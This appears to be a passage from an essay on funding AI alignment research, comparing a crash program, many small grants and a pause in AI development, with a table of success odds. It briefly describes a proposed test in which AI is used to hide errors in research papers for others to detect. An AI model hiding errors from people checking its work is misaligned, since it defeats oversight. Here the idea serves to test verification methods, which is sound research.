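Reliable AGI gets a "partly" for possibility because current models mostly behave as intended, but nobody has shown that this will continue as they become more capable. Hidden tests provide a partial measure of progress. Researchers can list approaches, such as better training data or examining a model's internal activity, but not everything that might go wrong. AGI itself scored 2½, so on this rough scale people know more about how to build it than about how to make it reliable.

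The most ambitious goal scores the same as the Human Brain Project. No one has an example of a mind far more capable than people that reliably does what people want, or a well-tested theory that such a mind is possible. A "no" here means that nobody knows whether it is possible, and it may well be. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to reach this goal.

A low score is mainly a reason not to promise a date. That is awkward for alignment, because the need to meet a deadline is the reason for having a crash program. HIV treatment is the most encouraging precedent because it succeeded despite a low score, but its researchers could learn from each failed drug without putting everyone else at risk.

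### A crash program, small bets or more time

The sponsor of a crash program for alignment could spend money fairly safely on secure data centers, hidden tests and computing power for outside researchers. It could also pay for research on how to check results, which seems to be the scarcest ability. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether AI agents reach the right conclusions when given the records of finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. Researchers could measure their progress on both tasks because the answers are already known.

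Committing most of the money to one theory of alignment would be much riskier. The cancer program did something similar when it searched for a human cancer virus. Many small grants protect against that mistake, and they cost very little by the standards of AI companies. But a grant of £450,000 can't pay to train a leading model, and people who study the newest systems need access that only the companies can give.

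Small grants to people may also be worth more now that AI agents are cheap, if people's ideas vary more than the agents' do. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues started 30 sets of agents from human ideas, and these agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But the problems had good tests, so the agents could recover from a poor start. A fresh idea probably matters more on problems where nobody can tell a good start from a bad one.

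The remaining option is to slow down AI development. Another commenter on van Merwijk's post wanted researchers to learn to read an AI system's predictions about what it would do with internet access. If those predictions were alarming enough, governments might agree to strict controls that gave alignment researchers 30 years instead of five.

The table uses illustrative numbers to show what extra time could be worth. It assumes that the chance of solving alignment is the same every year.

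| Chance of success each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

Doubling the pace of research and doubling the time available have almost the same effect. Unless AI agents can do most of the work, doubling the pace would probably take much more than twice the money, judging by what happened when the US government doubled the NIH's budget. Doubling the time would take little extra research money, but it would delay whatever good AGI could do. It would also require rival companies and countries to keep an agreement that each would be tempted to break. Hammond called a worldwide crackdown on AI research implausible and argued for mastering the technology instead of slowing it.

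He also thought researchers needed more powerful models to learn how they go wrong. If so, a pause would add years but lower the chance of success in each one. The National Ignition Facility is a precedent, because its physicists found out what was wrong with their fuel pellets only after they had the laser. But the agents in the hidden-test study did most of their experiments on models small enough to train on a single chip. Alignment researchers could keep doing that kind of work for years without anyone building a more powerful model, but they couldn't be sure the results would apply to one.
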